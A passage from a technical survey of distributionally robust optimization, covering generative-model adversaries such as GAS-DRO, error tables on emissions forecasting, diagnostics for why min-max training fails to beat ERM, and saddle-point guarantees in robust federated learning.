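The standard search gave the highest estimated loss, but the quadratic search found the more harmful shift in 96 of 100 repetitions. Thams and colleagues suspect that the standard search moved towards shifts for which the reweighted estimate was unreliable. A poor search usually makes a design look more robust than it is, but noise in the estimated loss can make it look less robust. In one typical shift found by the quadratic search, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women with lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. The designer can see from these changes which associations the classifier relies on.

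This experiment evaluates a finished model but does not train a robust one. It also uses the same attributes and image generator for the adversary and the test, so it does not test shifts in anything other than those attributes. The adversary can only reweight kinds of cases already in the training distribution, so it cannot represent a new camera that changes the images themselves. Thams and colleagues warn that if the chosen shifts omit an important real change, a low worst-case loss gives false confidence.

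### Adversaries built from generative models

A generative model can produce cases that do not occur in the training data. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, make its parameters the adversary's choice. Their method, GAS-DRO, mainly uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. If y stands for the generator's parameters and J(y) for how badly it reconstructs the training data, the objective is

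F(x) = max over y with J(y) ≤ ε of [ average loss of x on data generated with y ]

The limit on J permits new data because it only requires the generator to keep producing the old data. Suppose a generator reproduces the training distribution 90% of the time and creates entirely new conditions the other 10%. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the training distribution to the generator's is then ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. Ordinary Kullback-Leibler DRO measures the divergence in the opposite direction, where it is infinite.

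However, the value is 0.105 whether the new winds reach 20 metres per second or 200. Whether the new conditions are realistic therefore depends on how the generator behaves beyond its training data, which the limit does not directly control.

Wen and Yang trained a model to forecast values such as the carbon emissions of electricity from recent readings. They used Californian data from 2023 and 2024, and tested on California in 2021 and 2022 and on Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom from 2021 to 2024. These are natural shifts that the adversary did not model explicitly. The table gives mean squared errors over the 14 test sets:

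| Method | Average error | Error on the worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| Kullback-Leibler DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary training with extra generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| P-DRO, a generator within a Kullback-Leibler limit | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| DRAGEN, a Wasserstein ball inside a generator | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

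GAS-DRO had the lowest error on every test set. But adding generated data without an adversary achieved about 60% of GAS-DRO's average improvement over ordinary training, and did better on average than both classical forms of DRO. The adversary seems to account for the remaining 40%, if Wen and Yang tuned all the methods equally well and without using the test regions.

Ordinary training has an error of 0.0183 on California in 2022, even though this test set is the closest to the training data. The error is 0.0078 with generated data and 0.0047 for GAS-DRO. The ordinary model may have fitted poorly because it had only 438 training sequences. If so, part of the gain on the other test sets comes from a better fit instead of robustness to shift. Errors on new data from the training period would help to separate the two.

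*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) presents an earlier version of the method. It reports identical errors on the same data, so it is not independent confirmation. It also says that every method does better when the shift is smaller, as measured by Wasserstein distance. The fuller results from 2026 contradict this, so distance alone does not determine how much a shift harms a model. Queensland in 2021 is the farthest test set from the training data, but GAS-DRO's error there is 0.0186, compared with 0.0509 for Queensland in 2023, which is closer.

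Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, identify another weakness in these sets. A generator can reconstruct the training data well on average and still be badly wrong in rare situations. For example, a limit averaged over all days may be of little use to a shop deciding how much to stock on a stormy day. They instead compare samples from the original and adversarial generators in the specific situation, using a measure related to Wasserstein distance that also works when the original generator is a black box. They report 60% less regret in stocking decisions in rare situations, and 50% fewer collisions in a navigation task that uses a generator of pedestrian movements. Both figures are relative to trusting the original generator, so they do not show an advantage over other robust methods.

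### Why a robust model may fail to help

When a min-max method fails to beat ERM on new data, the uncertainty set may have been wrong, the optimiser may have found a poor solution, or the design may have given up average accuracy to improve its worst case. The final score does not distinguish these explanations, but measurements taken along the way can:

| Min-max model compared with ERM | Likely explanation |
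|---|---|
| Its worst loss over the set is no lower in training | Poor optimisation |
| Its worst loss is lower in training, but not on new examples from the same groups | Overfitting |
| Its worst loss is lower on new examples from the same groups, but not in the new domains | Wrong uncertainty set |
| It does better in the worst new domain but worse on average | Cost of caution |

The coverage bound also implies that a new hospital lies outside the set if the model's loss there exceeds its true worst-case loss over the set by more than sampling error. For group DRO, estimating the worst-case loss requires only the loss on held-out data from each training hospital. For image perturbations, it requires a strong search for the worst perturbation, because underestimating the maximum can make a covered shift look uncovered.

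In *WILDS*, group DRO helped only where the test groups were known, which suggests that the uncertainty set is often the problem. A trade-off of average performance for worst-case performance is a less likely explanation for FMoW and PovertyMap, because FMoW already scores the worst region and PovertyMap the worse of urban and rural areas. The trade-off could still contribute if the adversary weighted different groups from those in the score. On iWildCam, poor optimisation or overfitting is also plausible, because with hundreds of cameras, the one with the highest loss may just have a few unusually blurred or difficult photographs.

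DomainBed is harder to interpret because its main scores are averages, while group DRO optimizes for the worst domain. Choosing settings by their performance on the test domain removed group DRO's deficit on the other six datasets but not on DomainNet, so a bad choice among the 20 combinations of settings does not explain that deficit.

The lower initial accuracy of adversarially trained image models can hide a gain in robustness to natural shift. The robust ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ones on unchanged images. If such a network lost 5 points less than an ordinary one under a natural shift, it would still be 3.5 points less accurate on the shifted images. Comparing it with an ordinary network of the same initial accuracy would show the gain, but a designer who only needs the most accurate model would still choose the more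 accurate ordinary network.

A more direct experiment changes either the set or the search and keeps the other fixed. Thams and colleagues change only the search, applying two searches to the same model and set. To test the set, a researcher could add some data from the new hospital as an extra group and then compare ERM with group DRO on the enlarged training data. If group DRO beats ERM only after this addition, the original set was too narrow. The mixed training in *WILDS* covers half of this experiment, because Koh and colleagues report it for ERM but not for group DRO. Wen and Yang's comparison changes the set and the search together, so it cannot show which produced the gain.

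### Whether these experiments test saddle points

Low error on new data also does not show that the model is part of a local saddle point. The group DRO comparisons in DomainBed and *WILDS* select models by validation accuracy and do not check whether the parameters would stay the same if the group weights were held fixed. GAS-DRO is not designed to find a saddle point either. It uses the near-exact worst-case method that Jin and colleagues analysed, and its theorem concerns nearly stationary points of F. The theorem's bound on the adversary's error has no term for a failure to optimise the generator, although that optimisation problem is not concave. Zhang and colleagues say their algorithm generally finds an approximately stationary adversary, not a certified worst case.

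Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Learning*, come closer. They train one model on images that stay on many separate phones, and let an adversary distort each phone's images z in the same way,

z → Λz + δ

with a penalty for large distortions. The matrix Λ can represent a change of contrast and δ a change of brightness. Raising contrast by 20% moves a colour value of 200 to 240, which is five times the usual limit of 8 in adversarial training, so this set contains large but structured changes that real cameras might cause.

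Reisizadeh and colleagues use a form of GDA and prove that it finds saddle points under a two-sided Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. For the designer, this requires

‖gradient of f in x‖² ≥ 2μ · (f(x, y) − lowest loss against y)

for some μ > 0, with a matching condition for the adversary. When both gradients are zero, each side is then at its global optimum against the other, so every such pair is a global saddle point. The proof therefore says nothing about saddle points that are only local. Under distortions of the kind the adversary modelled, Reisizadeh and colleagues report gains over standard federated learning and adversarial training. Their model also resists FGSM and PGD attacks better than one from standard federated learning. Those attacks change each image separately, so they differ from the modelled distortions, but they are synthetic too, and neither result tests a natural shift.

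Testing whether a local saddle point is useful would require comparing two models with the same worst-case loss on the training groups, one that passes the frozen-weights check and one, perhaps stopped early, that fails it. If the first did consistently better in new hospitals over many runs, the saddle property itself might be useful. None of the comparisons above includes such a pair.
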